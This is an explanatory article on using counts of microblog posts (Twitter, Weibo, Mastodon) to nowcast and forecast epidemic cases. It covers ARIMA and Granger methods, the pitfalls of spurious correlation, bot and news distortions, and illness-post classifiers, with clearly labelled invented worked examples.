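# Forecasting epidemic cases from microblog posts, and how automated posts bias the forecasts

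## Why posts can run ahead of official case counts

Forecasters can count public microblog posts about a disease to estimate how many cases health authorities will soon report. Lamsal, Harwood and Read (2022), in *Socially Enhanced Situation Awareness from Microblogs using Artificial Intelligence*, describe microblogs as online broadcasting services where users post updates of limited length. The best known are Twitter, now called X, and the Chinese service Weibo. Some people who fall ill post about it before they see a doctor, and a program can count their posts the same day. The count also includes posts not written by sick people, such as those produced by software, and enough of these automated posts can raise the forecast even when the number of patients has not changed.

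The idea of forecasting cases from posts grew out of research on web searches. Gunther Eysenbach, a health informatics researcher in Toronto, introduced the concept of "infodemiology" in 2002 to measure health misinformation (Mackey, Baur and Eysenbach 2022, *Advancing Infodemiology in a Digital Intensive Era*). In 2006 he showed that flu-related Google searches in Canada tracked the following week's flu cases. Google did not share its search data, so he bought an advertisement that appeared with flu searches and used its statistics. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach 2009) introduced the name "infoveillance" for the use of online information for surveillance, and described a system that monitored Twitter for phrases such as "I have fever". By then Google had its own search-based estimator, Google Flu Trends. The 2009 swine flu pandemic produced the first large body of posts, and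 Chew and Eysenbach (2010) archived more than two million of them for *Pandemics in the Age of Twitter*. *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages* (Culotta 2010) searched over 500 million messages for a few flu-related words and found a correlation of 0.95 with US flu statistics (1 is a perfect match). Lampos and Cristianini had reached 0.97 for the United Kingdom earlier that year. *The Use of Twitter to Track Levels of Disease Activity* (Signorini, Segre and Polgreen 2011) tracked both the spread of swine flu and public concern about it.

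A volume feature is any number that comes from counting posts. Forecasters use three kinds. The first counts every post about the disease, the second counts only those on one theme, such as symptoms or vaccines, and the third counts only those with one sentiment, such as negative posts.

An automated account, or bot, uses software to produce or trigger its posts. Many bots are harmless and openly labelled. One might post a newspaper's headlines, another the health department's daily case figure, and both might state in their profiles that they are automated. Such posts are a problem for a forecaster only because each one adds one to the count, just as a patient's complaint does, unless someone removes it.

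### One infection, day by day

Consider an invented patient who catches COVID-19.

| Day | Event | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infection | Nowhere |
| 5 | Fever begins; that evening she posts that she cannot get out of bed | Post count |
| 7 | She takes a test | Clinic's files |
| 8 | The result comes back positive | Laboratory's files |
| 10 | The health authority publishes the case | Official case count |

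Her post appears five days before her case enters the official count. The dates are made up, but the intervals are realistic. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, gives about five days from infection to symptoms for the original strain of the virus and closer to three for the later Omicron variant. Belgian patients with symptoms took a test 2.3 days after falling ill, on average, and had their positive result after 2.9 days, according to *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium*. Harris estimated that cases in New York City in the late summer of 2020 took a further 3.3 days after the test to appear in the city's figures.

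An illness post cannot come before the first symptom, so it can run ahead of the official count by at most the time from symptom to publication. That time varies widely between diseases. US flu statistics ran one to two weeks late when Culotta wrote. In the whooping cough outbreak described in *Post-Pandemic Resurgence of Pertussis in Southeastern Romania, 2024*, the median was 14 days, 11 of which passed before anyone took a sample. A post about a cough could in principle have appeared almost two weeks early there, but neither the patient nor anyone counting posts would have known yet that it was whooping cough. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* notes that searches, posts and other data from before diagnosis are earlier but less specific, so a rise in flu can look like a rise in COVID-19.

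Many sick people also post nothing about their illness. Bodnar, Barclay and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ground Validation of Online Diagnosis with Twitter and Medical Records*, obtained flu diagnoses from a university health service and read the Twitter accounts of the patients, who were mostly students. Of 35 who had posted during the month of their illness, 17 mentioned being sick, in 58 of 1,609 posts. Conversely, Aramaki and colleagues found that 42% of tweets containing the word "influenza" did not refer to actual flu, according to *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019). Post counts can still follow an epidemic if the share of patients who post and the share of irrelevant posts stay fairly steady, but a burst of news coverage or automated posts breaks that condition.

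### What the official count misses, and how a nowcast fills it in

The official case counts that forecasters try to predict omit some infections and record others late. Harris separates three causes: people who never take a test, the delay before others take one, and the delay between the test and the published count. On the first, he cites evidence that up to 75% of infections went unreported during the Omicron wave. A model of case counts therefore predicts how a testing system behaves as well as how a virus spreads. A post about an illness that never led to a test has no matching case in the official counts.

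Because of reporting delays, case counts for the latest days always look too low. On 26 September 2020, New York's published data showed 456 cases diagnosed on 21 September but only 11 diagnosed on the 26th, because most of the recent results had yet to arrive. Harris estimated from earlier weeks that 87% of cases reach the city's figures within five days of the test. Dividing 456 by 0.87 gave an estimate of 524 cases for 21 September, and the count eventually settled at 513.

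That calculation is a nowcast, an estimate of a figure for today or the recent past that authorities have not yet fully reported. A forecast estimates a figure for a future day or week. Harris used only the usual pattern of reporting delays, not posts. Where those delays are stable and someone has kept the successive versions of the data, this method is a good alternative to a nowcast from posts.

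### Predicting cases from past cases

Case counts change gradually, since today's patients infect next week's. An autoregressive model exploits this by predicting a series from its own earlier values:

$$y_t = a + b_1 y_{t-1} + b_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + b_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the case count in week $t$, $p$ is the number of past weeks the model uses, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the count it does not predict. Each week back in time is a lag, so $y_{t-1}$ is the count at lag one. The forecaster chooses the weights $b$ that minimize the squared errors over past weeks.

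Suppose such a fit gives a simple rule: next week's cases = 1.2 × this week's cases. A second model adds the post count at lag one: next week's cases = 0.8 × this week's cases + 0.5 × this week's illness posts. In the invented series below, the epidemic slows and then starts to decline.

| Week | Reported cases | Illness posts | Forecast from cases alone | Forecast from cases and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
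| 1 | 100 | 80 | | |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | | |
| 3 | 150 | 90 | 144 | 146 |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | 180 | 165 |
| 5 | 140 | 30 | 192 | 148 |

The rule based on cases alone can only continue the growth, so it overshoots badly in week 5. The posts began to fall in week 3, two weeks before the cases did, and the second model's forecasts respond to that fall. These numbers make the posts look more useful than they are. Because the model gives each post a weight of 0.5, a hundred false posts in week 4, from whatever source, would have raised the forecast for week 5 from 148 to 198, making it less accurate than the forecast from cases alone.

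Most studies in this field use a somewhat richer version called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). Its three settings are $p$, the number of past values it uses; $d$, the number of times the modeller replaces the series with its week-to-week changes to remove a trend; and $q$, the number of past forecast errors it uses. ARIMAX adds an exogenous variable, meaning an outside series such as a post count. *Comparing Social media and Google to detect and predict severe epidemics*, for example, uses Twitter messages as the exogenous variable to predict weekly flu cases.

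Two measures of error recur. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. The model that uses only case counts missed by 6, 20 and 52 cases, so its RMSE is the square root of (36 + 400 + 2,704) / 3, or about 32 cases. With posts added, the misses are 4, 5 and 8, and the RMSE is about 6. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the misses as percentages of the true values. The first model's misses of 4%, 12.5% and 37% give a MAPE of about 18%, compared with 4% for the second. An RMSE of 32 may be very poor for a town and very good for a country, whereas percentages allow a comparison between the two. MAPE can exaggerate errors when counts are close to zero. A forecast of four cases for a week that had two is 100% wrong, even though a miss of two cases hardly matters.

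Neither measure accounts for how sure the forecaster claimed to be. A prediction interval expresses this as a range that should contain the true figure a stated share of the time, usually 95%. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) compared a new nowcasting method with an established one on 170 weeks of US flu-like illness. The established method had the smaller average error, 609 cases against 693, but its 95% intervals were so narrow that they never contained the final count. The new method's intervals contained it every week, so they were too wide. For dengue in Puerto Rico, the new method's intervals contained the final count in 87% of weeks.

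### Why correlation is the wrong test

A post count can match the case count closely and still be useless for prediction. The extreme case is the labelled bot that posts the health department's daily figure. A series made from those figures would correlate perfectly with reported cases but give a forecaster who already has the reports no new information. Culotta found a milder example in messages containing "flu shot", which correlated with flu rates at above 0.9, though a vaccination campaign could multiply them in a week when nobody was falling ill.

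A correlation between this week's posts and next week's cases does not show that posts improve forecasts, because last week's cases also correlate with next week's. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, so they fit an autoregressive model with and without the outside signal and compare the forecasts. Their five signals came from insurance claims, a symptom survey and Google searches rather than posts. Each improved the forecasts overall, but mostly when cases were flat or falling. Only the search signal gave a notable gain during upswings, when early warning matters most.

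The economist Clive Granger turned this comparison into a formal definition in 1969. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the second beyond what the second's own past gives. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) sets out the usual version. The analyst fits one model using only the second series' past and a larger model that adds the first's, then divides the smaller model's squared errors by the larger's. A ratio well above one is evidence for the added series, and the analyst uses a significance test to check whether chance alone could have produced it. The invented forecasts above give 3,140 against 105, a ratio of about 30, but three weeks are far too few for such a test.

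The word "causes" is misleading here because posts predict cases without producing them. An infection leads first to a post and later to a reported case. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an overview of causal methods for time series, treats Granger's criterion as predictive causality, which cannot establish real causation without further assumptions. Prediction is enough for a forecaster, but the link between posts and cases may not hold once something other than infection changes the number of posts.

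Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014), in *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, ran the with-and-without comparison on posts over three US flu seasons. Their baseline predicted the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness from the three latest weekly figures. The second model added an estimate from the current week's tweets, after a chain of classifiers had tried to keep only messages about actual infections:

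$$y_{t+k} = c\,x_t + \sum_{j=1}^{3} b_j\,\tilde{y}_{t-j}$$

In this equation, $x_t$ is the Twitter estimate for week $t$, $c$ and the three $b_j$ are the fitted weights, and $\tilde{y}$ marks official figures as they stood at the time, before later corrections. The result is a nowcast when $k = 0$ and a forecast $k$ weeks ahead when $k > 0$. Adding tweets cut the nowcast's average error from 0.27 to 0.19 percentage points, or 30%, and cut the average error of forecasts up to ten weeks ahead by 17 to 28%. Without past cases, tweets did worse than the baseline in all three seasons.

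When Paul and colleagues gave both models the final, corrected flu figures, which no forecaster could have had at the time, the benefit of adding tweets to the nowcast shrank from 30% to 6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from compensating for errors in the official data that had not yet been corrected.

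## Counting every post about a disease

The simplest volume feature is the total number of posts that mention a disease. A forecaster picks keywords, downloads the matching posts through the platform's API (its interface for outside programs), assigns them to a country or city, and counts them by day. A regression then relates each day's cases to the number of posts a few days earlier. The method doesn't need software to interpret the posts, so researchers could apply it within weeks of the first COVID-19 outbreaks.

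### One keyword in Germany

Skiera, Jürgensmeier and colleagues (2020), in *How to Best Predict the Daily Number of New Infections of Covid-19*, used a single keyword, "corona". They collected German-language tweets containing it from 20 January to 28 March 2020 and tried different delays between tweets and cases. Three days worked best. They then fitted this regression to 26 days in March:

$$\log y_t = 0.232 + 1.724 \log x_{t-3} - 0.685\,w_t$$

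Here $y_t$ is the official number of new cases on day $t$, $x_{t-3}$ is the relative number of tweets three days earlier, and $w_t$ is 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise. The weekend term halves the prediction because German health departments reported incompletely on Saturdays and Sundays. Because the model uses logarithms, doubling the tweets always multiplies the predicted cases by $2^{1.724}$, or about 3.3. This steep relationship suited a month in which cases grew faster than tweets, but the forecast also more than triples when something other than the epidemic, such as software, doubles the tweets.

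The model had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 59.8% on the same days that Skiera and colleagues used to fit it. A model based on Google searches for the same word did somewhat better, at 50.8%. Both models predicted too few cases at the end of the period. Neither included past cases, so we can't tell from these results whether adding tweets would improve a forecast based on past cases.

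### What changes the count before anyone falls ill

The choice of keywords can change the count severalfold. *Tweet Analysis for Enhancement of COVID-19 Epidemic Simulation* (2021) compared sets of Japanese keywords. Among tweets with emojis, general COVID-19 words returned 29,484 a day and symptom words 3,597. Another set, the phrases for "number of infected people" and "number of confirmed positive cases", returned 6,518 tweets a day in total, of which only 232 contained an emoji. Most of the tweets without emojis were probably news items or repeated official figures.

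Keywords also go out of date. For *A first look at COVID-19 information and misinformation sharing on Twitter*, Singh, Bansal and colleagues (2020) started collecting tweets in January and added hashtags in mid-March as the conversation changed. A new hashtag can raise the count on the day a researcher adds it. A fault in Twitter's API also made some of the project's hashtags unavailable from 13 to 15 March, and the count dropped just as the epidemic was accelerating.

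Retweets, which repeat another user's post, matter even more. Singh and colleagues collected 2.8 million original tweets and 18.2 million retweets, so including retweets made the count more than seven times as large. The imbalance was greater in Nigeria, where *Using SNSs for early detection of disease outbreak in developing countries* reports 1,484 original tweets and 66,505 retweets over eleven weeks. Because a retweet takes one click, a patient's complaint about her fever can go viral and add thousands to the count, even though it describes only one case. Leaving retweets out removes this problem, but in Nigeria it would have left about 20 tweets a day for the whole country.

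There are several ways to work out where a post came from:

- **Geotag.** The user attaches a location when writing the post. This is the most reliable method, but Twitter did not switch geotags on by default, and typically about 1% of posts or fewer carry one. Sun and Gloor (2021), in *Assessing the Predictive Power of Online Social Media to Analyze COVID-19 Outbreaks*, used geotagged tweets to make a separate count for each of the 50 US states.
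- **Profile.** Many users name a place in their profile, and a geocoding program can turn "Moselle" into "Moselle, Lorraine, France". This covers more users, but the profile still says Moselle when its owner is in Spain.
- **Language.** Skiera and colleagues treated German as a stand-in for Germany. That brings in Austrians and Swiss and leaves out anyone in Germany who tweets in another language.
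- **Places mentioned.** Singh and colleagues assigned a tweet about Italy to Italy, wherever its writer was. Across countries, these counts had a correlation of 0.75 with geotagged counts once they excluded China.

Dividing posts by place can leave very few to count. In *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Information on Twitter in the Greater Region*, Chen, Zhong and Pang (2020) started with 52 million tweets from around the world and used profile locations to find those from the Greater Region, which consists of Luxembourg and neighbouring parts of Belgium, Germany and France. Only 35,329 tweets remained for the region and 7,512 for Luxembourg itself, or about 55 a day for Luxembourg. One automated account posting every hour would have raised Luxembourg's count by more than 40%.

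Cleaning the data removes more posts. For *Public Perceptions and Attitudes Toward COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Across Six Countries*, Doogan, Buntine and colleagues (2020) began with 2.59 million tweets and kept 777,869 after removing duplicates, other languages and very short messages. They were studying opinions on lockdowns and masks, for which longer messages are more useful. Removing short messages could harm a forecast, because it would delete reports of symptoms such as "fever again, staying in bed".

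### How closely total counts followed cases

Achrekar and colleagues reported in 2011 that Twitter data made flu predictions more accurate. Their follow-up, *Twitter Improves Seasonal Influenza Prediction*, found high correlations between tweets and flu-like illness across US regions. In most regions, tweets most closely matched illness among people aged 5 to 24 and 25 to 49, who were probably also Twitter's most active users. Tweet counts might therefore barely rise during an outbreak in nursing homes.

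COVID-19 brought many more studies. Comito (2022), in *How COVID-19 information spread in US*, looked for peaks in the volume of tweets and grouped the words that occurred together in them. She reported a high correlation between tweets and confirmed US cases and concluded that Twitter was a reliable indicator of the epidemic's spread. A correlation alone cannot support that conclusion, as the figures from Singh and colleagues illustrate. They correlated each country's cases with tweets mentioning that country, shifting the tweets by up to five days in either direction. For China they did this with and without 12 February 2020, when a change in testing procedure produced a one-day spike in cases.

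| Tweets compared with cases | United States | Italy | China, all days | China without 12 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days later | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Same day | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Two days earlier | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Five days earlier | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

Singh and colleagues take these figures as a sign that tweets may rise and fall before cases do, but the Chinese figures give reasons for caution. Leaving out a single day raised the correlation at a five-day lead from 0.39 to 0.80. China also blocks Twitter, so most of the tweets about China must have come from people elsewhere who were following the news. Hardly any of them could have caught the virus in China, yet their tweets matched the Chinese case curve about as well as tweets about the United States matched the American curve.

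Sun and Gloor tested much longer leads. For each US state, they moved the tweet curve forward by up to 40 days and kept the shift that gave the highest correlation with cases up to the end of May 2020. The best correlation averaged 0.70, with tweets about 26 days ahead of cases. Massachusetts reached 0.80 at 27 days, and California 0.67 at more than 30.

Sun and Gloor describe the 26-day lead as the distance between the peaks of the two curves. This seems right, and it means that Americans talked most about the virus several weeks before the first wave of cases peaked. Patients' posts cannot explain so long a lead, because cases did not take nearly four weeks to get from first symptom to official count. Nobody could have used the interval in March, since cases had not yet peaked. Sun and Gloor also point out that people who hear more about the virus may be more likely to get tested, in which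 case attention would raise the official count without any change in infections.

To test whether the relationship held throughout the first wave, Chen and colleagues divided the wave into four periods using the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The first period was the 30 days ending when this number fell below 2.5 after its first peak. During those days, the correlation between tweets and cases was above 0.8, and it was strongest when tweets led cases by five or six days.

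In the second period the virus was still spreading freely, but tweets no longer helped to predict cases. Once containment measures began to work, tweets correlated moderately with cases from the same day or the day before, which is too late for a forecast. In the final period, as the epidemic shrank, the researchers again found no useful lead. They had hypothesized that tweets correlate strongly with cases and help to predict them, and they rejected both hypotheses for the epidemic as a whole.

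Even the good result for the first period has weaknesses. No regional case data existed for the French part of the Greater Region before 18 March, so Chen and colleagues entered zeros. Because the region's first period ended on 15 March, its case curve for that period included no French cases, though the separate figures for whole countries did not have this gap. Chen and colleagues also suggested that the lead might reflect the five or six days between infection and symptoms, but people cannot post about being ill before they have symptoms. More likely explanations are the delay between symptoms and the official count, and news from countries where the epidemic had started earlier.

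Doogan and colleagues compared six English-speaking countries from January to April 2020. They searched for hashtags specific to each country, because #COVID-19 alone would not have shown which country a tweet concerned. The number of daily tweets correlated strongly with daily cases in Australia (0.837) and New Zealand (0.747). The researchers found no statistically significant relationship in Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom or the United States.

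The difference seems to come from the epidemics rather than the tweets. Public attention faded in all six countries. Australia and New Zealand had brought their fairly small outbreaks under control, so cases there fell along with the tweets, while cases elsewhere kept climbing. If this explanation is right, the correlations were strong because tweets and cases happened to decline in the same weeks, and a forecaster could not have relied on that happening again.

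### Two rising curves correlate whatever their cause

Suppose that reported cases rise by about ten a day and that the number of subscribers to a new cookery podcast does the same. Each figure also fluctuates at random around its trend. We can write the two series as $x_t = at + u_t$ and $y_t = bt + v_t$, where $a$ and $b$ are the daily increases and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are fluctuations that have nothing to do with each other. Over $n$ days, their correlation will be roughly

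$$r \approx \frac{ab\,V}{\sqrt{(a^2V + \sigma_u^2)(b^2V + \sigma_v^2)}}, \qquad V = \frac{n^2-1}{12}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the day numbers from 1 to $n$, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the fluctuations. If both series rise by 10 a day and both fluctuations have a standard deviation of 50, the correlation is about 0.75 after 30 days and 0.92 after 60. The podcast now looks like an excellent indicator of the epidemic.

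Shifting one curve by five days does not expose the mistake. If the curves were straight lines, the correlation would be the same at every lead, because shifting a line sideways does not change its slope. Real curves bend, so some lead will always fit a little better than the others, and someone who tries 40 leads and reports the best will find a "lead" even between unrelated series.

One remedy is to compare daily changes instead of daily totals, as the $d$ setting in ARIMA does. The podcast's subscribers and the cases both change by ten a day plus noise, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the correlation falls to about zero. Another remedy is Granger's comparison of forecasts with and without the posts. The COVID-19 correlations in the previous section were calculated from daily totals, without either remedy. Many of them cover only the first rise of the epidemic,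 when almost anything connected with the virus was increasing.

### Why the link fades

If 1,000 people in a city fall ill on one day and 2% of them post about it, they produce 20 posts. Other people might write another 5,000 about school closures, politicians and the price of masks. Doubling the number of patients would then add 20 posts to the total, while a news story that made everyone else post 10% more would add 500. A total count therefore mainly measures public attention, and it follows the epidemic only as long as attention does.

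Much of that attention follows the news. The Nigerian study found 225 tweets about the virus in the week before Nigeria announced its first case. The following week, after a single confirmed case, there were 6,551, and the week after that only 825. *CoViD-19, learning from the past* tracked tweets about emergency calls in the Italian region of Lombardy during the first wave and concluded that social and political news set off most of the activity. One peak, on 14 March 2020, followed the death of an emergency-service operator.

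Published case figures are news, so they can prompt posts themselves. *Causal Modeling of Twitter Activity During COVID-19* (Gencoglu and Gruber, 2020) examined this effect in 12 European countries over 57 days, using an algorithm that searched for a graph of which variables influence which. In the resulting graph, the number of tweets on a given day was affected by that day's new infections and deaths, a lockdown announcement, and how many people in the country used Twitter, but not by the total number of infections so far.

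Gencoglu and Gruber then used the graph to predict whether a day had high or low Twitter activity in a country the model had not been trained on. The predictions scored 0.83 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate evidence about causes, because they had ruled out some directions of influence by hand before the search began. But it fits the common-sense idea that people post about a jump in cases when they see one.

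Attention also fades while infections continue. When Sun and Gloor extended their data from May to the end of September 2020, the best correlation between tweets and cases weakened across the 50 states. US Google searches for "coronavirus" had peaked in spring and then fallen to about the level of everyday searches such as "music" or "sports". By autumn people no longer needed general information about the virus, and many were tired of the subject. A regression fitted in spring, when there were many posts for each case, will therefore predict too few cases in autumn.

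There is some evidence against the fading. The GDELT Project's *Temporal Relationship Between Daily Reports Of COVID-19 Infections And Related GDELT* covered February 2020 to April 2021, well beyond the first wave. Tweets came before reported cases in all twelve countries it lists, including Brazil, India and the United States. However, news articles also came before cases in ten of the twelve, and journalists' own symptoms don't prompt those articles. A lead of this kind can therefore exist without any posts from sick people, and it does not show that the tweets would have improved a forecast based on recent cases.

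*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnosis on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* (2020) found that Weibo posts reporting illness predicted Chinese case counts up to 14 days ahead, while other Weibo posts about COVID-19 did not.

### Who can still count

Most of these studies relied on free data from Twitter, which is no longer available. The company announced the end of free API access in early 2023, after Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. Salathé and Mohanty (2025), in *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring*, put the reported price of full commercial access at about $42,000 a month, or half a million dollars a year. The cheapest tier supplied only a tiny fraction of the data researchers used to get for free, which might mean no tweets at all for a place like Luxembourg, with its 55 a day.

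Salathé and Mohanty cite a survey in which 60% of Twitter-based research projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. They attribute platforms' restrictions on researchers' access to the value of posts for training language models and to growing pressure over privacy. The European Union's Digital Services Act may eventually require large platforms to give researchers access again.

In the meantime, they propose using two smaller networks. Mastodon consists of thousands of independent servers with a free, open API, so no single owner can shut researchers out, although some servers forbid data collection without consent. In a pilot, Salathé and Mohanty collected more than 90 million Mastodon posts between September 2023 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to label each post's topic and mood, and whether it described a personal health experience or discussed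 health policy. A measurable share of the posts concerned health, enough for continuous monitoring. The pilot did not compare the counts with reported cases, so it doesn't show whether the posts can predict them.

The other candidate is Bluesky, which launched in 2023 and also lets researchers collect its data. An analysis of about five million users in its first year found patterns of use very similar to Twitter's. Both networks are small. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, rivals such as Bluesky and Mastodon had a worldwide reach of 2% or less for news. Their users also lean to the left, partly because people who left Twitter chose their new platform according to their politics.

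Salathé and Mohanty argue that size and politics need not rule these networks out. Twitter was not much larger when the early flu studies succeeded, and a forecaster does not need a representative sample as long as the share of users who mention symptoms rises and falls with the disease. Their argument is reasonable for tracking flu or COVID-19 across a whole country, but much less so for a rare disease or a single town. It also depends on a fairly stable group of users, which a growing network does not have. If a million people leave X for Bluesky in a week, posts about flu will increase on Bluesky even if flu does not, so a forecaster would at least have to divide the number of flu posts by the total number of posts.

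## Counting posts by theme or by sentiment

Dividing the number of flu posts by the number of all posts corrects for the network's growth, but it still counts posts by people who write about flu without having it. To track actual illness more closely, some forecasters count only illness posts, in which people report symptoms or a diagnosis in themselves or someone they know. Others measure the mood of all posts about the disease, assuming that people write more unhappily when more of them are ill.

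### From labelled examples to a daily count

A keyword search for "flu" finds both "I have the flu" and "worried about the flu". To separate them, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. They first label a few thousand posts by hand, as in these four invented examples. The last column shows what a trained classifier might output for each post.

| Post | Label | Reason | Probability of illness |
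|---|---|---|---|
| "Third day in bed with the flu" | Illness | The writer is ill | 0.73 |
| "My son has the flu and I'm worried" | Illness | The writer knows the patient | 0.73 |
| "So worried about this flu going round" | Other | Fear, but no patient | 0.12 |
| "Flu shot at noon, wish me luck" | Other | Prevention | 0.02 |

A common type of classifier, logistic regression, gives a weight to each feature of a post, such as a word or phrase. It adds the weights to get a score $s$ and converts the score to a probability:

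$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training chooses the weights that best reproduce the hand labels. Suppose every post starts at −1, "in bed" adds 2, "has the flu" adds 3, "worried" subtracts 1 and "flu shot" subtracts 3. The post about the son then scores −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The third post scores −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. The program scores millions of unlabelled posts this way, counts those with a probability above 0.5, and divides each day's count by the total number of posts on the platform that day.

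Researchers describe a classifier's mistakes using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the posts it labels as illness posts that are labeled correctly, and recall is the share of all illness posts that it finds. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as $2PR/(P+R)$, where 1 is perfect.

Mistaking other posts for illness posts harms a forecast more than missing real ones. A classifier might find 80% of illness posts and mistake 5% of other flu posts for them. On a day with 100 illness posts and 1,000 others, it would count 80 + 50 = 130. If a press conference raised the others to 5,000, it would count 80 + 250 = 330, although nobody else had fallen ill. The same would happen if software wrote the extra 4,000 posts. Missing 20% of illness posts hardly matters, because the regression that converts posts into cases corrects for any share that stays constant.

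### Infection and worry in flu tweets

In 2011, Aramaki and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out tweets that referred to actual flu. Lamb, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *Separating Fact from Fear*, point out that such early classifiers relied on short sequences of words, which is a weakness when "I am getting a serious case of the flu" and "I am getting a flu shot" begin the same way. They added features for the noun that follows the verb, for question marks, and for numbers, which often come from news about how many people have the flu.

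Paid online workers labelled each tweet three times. Lamb and colleagues dropped the workers who did badly on tweets with known answers, but still had to correct 13.5% of the remaining labels by hand. Of the final 11,990 tweets, 53% reported an infection and 47% only awareness of flu. The new features raised the F1 score for telling these apart only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.799. The score fell to 0.725 when the program also had to find the flu tweets first, as it would in practice.

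The weekly counts correlated with US figures for flu-like illness as follows:

| Count | 2009–2010 | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with flu keywords | 0.977 | 0.660 |
| All tweets classified as being about flu | 0.983 | 0.725 |
| Infection tweets | 0.990 | 0.799 |
| Infection tweets about the writer only | 0.975 | 0.666 |

During the swine flu pandemic, every method of counting posts matched the flu data well. The classifier made a real difference only in the mild 2011–2012 season. Excluding posts about other people's infections made the match worse, and Lamb and colleagues could not explain why.

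Their counts also allow a rough estimate of how often the classifier mistakes worry for infection. On 11 June 2009, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, awareness tweets rose by 282% and infection tweets by 53%. If the two kinds were equally common the day before and no additional infections contributed to the rise, mislabeling about one in six of the extra tweets would have been enough to produce the 53% increase.

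A fairer test of a classifier uses a flu season that began after it was built. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) ran such a test in 2012–2013, reported in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*. Their system passed tweets through three classifiers in turn, which looked for tweets about health, then flu, then an actual infection. They had trained the last two on tweets from earlier seasons. The same researchers later tested the use of tweets in flu forecasts.

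The system found 104,200 infection tweets from the United States between October and May. Their weekly count correlated at 0.93 with doctor visits for flu-like illness, compared with 0.75 for a keyword count, and had less than half the average error. In the 13 weeks when flu activity changed most, the infection count moved in the right direction 11 times and the keyword count 6 times. In its own blind evaluation against emergency visits, New York City's health department found correlations of 0.88 for infection tweets and 0.72 for keywords.

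Most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring posts about the news. The keyword count jumped after a government press release about flu on 3 December 2012 and again after a press conference on bird flu in China on 5 April, while the infection count rose only slightly or not at all. *Lightweight methods to estimate statistics from Twitter* reached a similar result by simulating false outbreaks, in which irrelevant messages suddenly multiply. Adding a classifier made the false alarms less severe without making the estimates less accurate.

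Broniatowski and colleagues also removed the trend from both series before correlating them, which most of the COVID-19 studies in the previous section did not do. The correlation was then 0.82 for the infection count and 0.78 for the keyword count, a difference that could be due to chance. The classifier's clearest benefit was therefore in following the overall shape of the season. Infection tweets did not rise before doctor visits did, but they were available up to two weeks before the official figures, which makes them useful for nowcasting.

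### Illness posts on Weibo

The largest study of illness posts comes from China. In *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020) started with 5 million active Weibo users. They added everyone who followed those users or whom those users followed, and repeated this until no new names appeared. This produced a pool of 250 million users, about half of Weibo's monthly total. They filtered out bots but gave no details of how they did it.

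They searched the pool's posts from November 2019 to March 2020 for 167 keywords and removed reposts, which left about 15 million posts. Eleven people labelled 11,575 of these, and a classifier trained on the labels sorted the rest. It put 492,293 posts, or 3.3%, in the illness category. Four-fifths of those were about the writer or the writer's immediate family.

Shen and colleagues then ran a Granger test on 122 days of case counts. They used day-to-day changes instead of daily totals, which protects against the false correlation between two rising curves. Their model has this form:

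$$C_t = a + \sum_i b_i C_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{20} c_i S_{t-i} + d\,I_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$C_t$ is the change in new cases from the day before, and $S_t$ is the change in illness posts per million Weibo posts. $I_t$ is 1 on 12 February 2020, when Hubei province changed its definition of a case, and 0 on all other days. If illness posts don't improve a forecast based on past cases, the weights $c_i$ should be close to zero.

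An increase of one standard deviation in illness posts was associated with 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations more new cases on each of the following 14 days. Adding these posts raised the share of variance the model explained by 12.8 percentage points. Other posts about COVID-19 were weaker predictors.

Among the 3% of posts with a geotag, the lead was up to 19 days in Hubei and 2 to 8 days elsewhere. The longer lead in Hubei makes sense because tests were so scarce there that many residents posted on Weibo to ask for one. A long time could therefore pass between a patient's post and an official diagnosis.

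The model predicts each day's cases from posts on the previous 20 days, including the day before, so the 14-day lead does not show that it can forecast cases two weeks ahead. Someone making that forecast would not yet have the posts from the 13 days in between, and Shen and colleagues did not test how well the older posts predict cases on their own. They also evaluated the model on the same 122 days they fitted it to. With more than 20 weights, it could have fitted quirks of that one epidemic, and nobody tested it on later dates.

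It is also unclear how many of the posts the classifier counted were about illness. Its F1 score was 0.88, but recall exactly equals accuracy for all seven algorithms that Shen and colleagues tried. This happens when analysts average recall over all categories in proportion to their size, so the score is probably a poor measure of how well the classifier identified the small illness category. If it mistook only 2% of the 14.5 million other posts for illness posts, those errors would make up well over half of the posts it counted.

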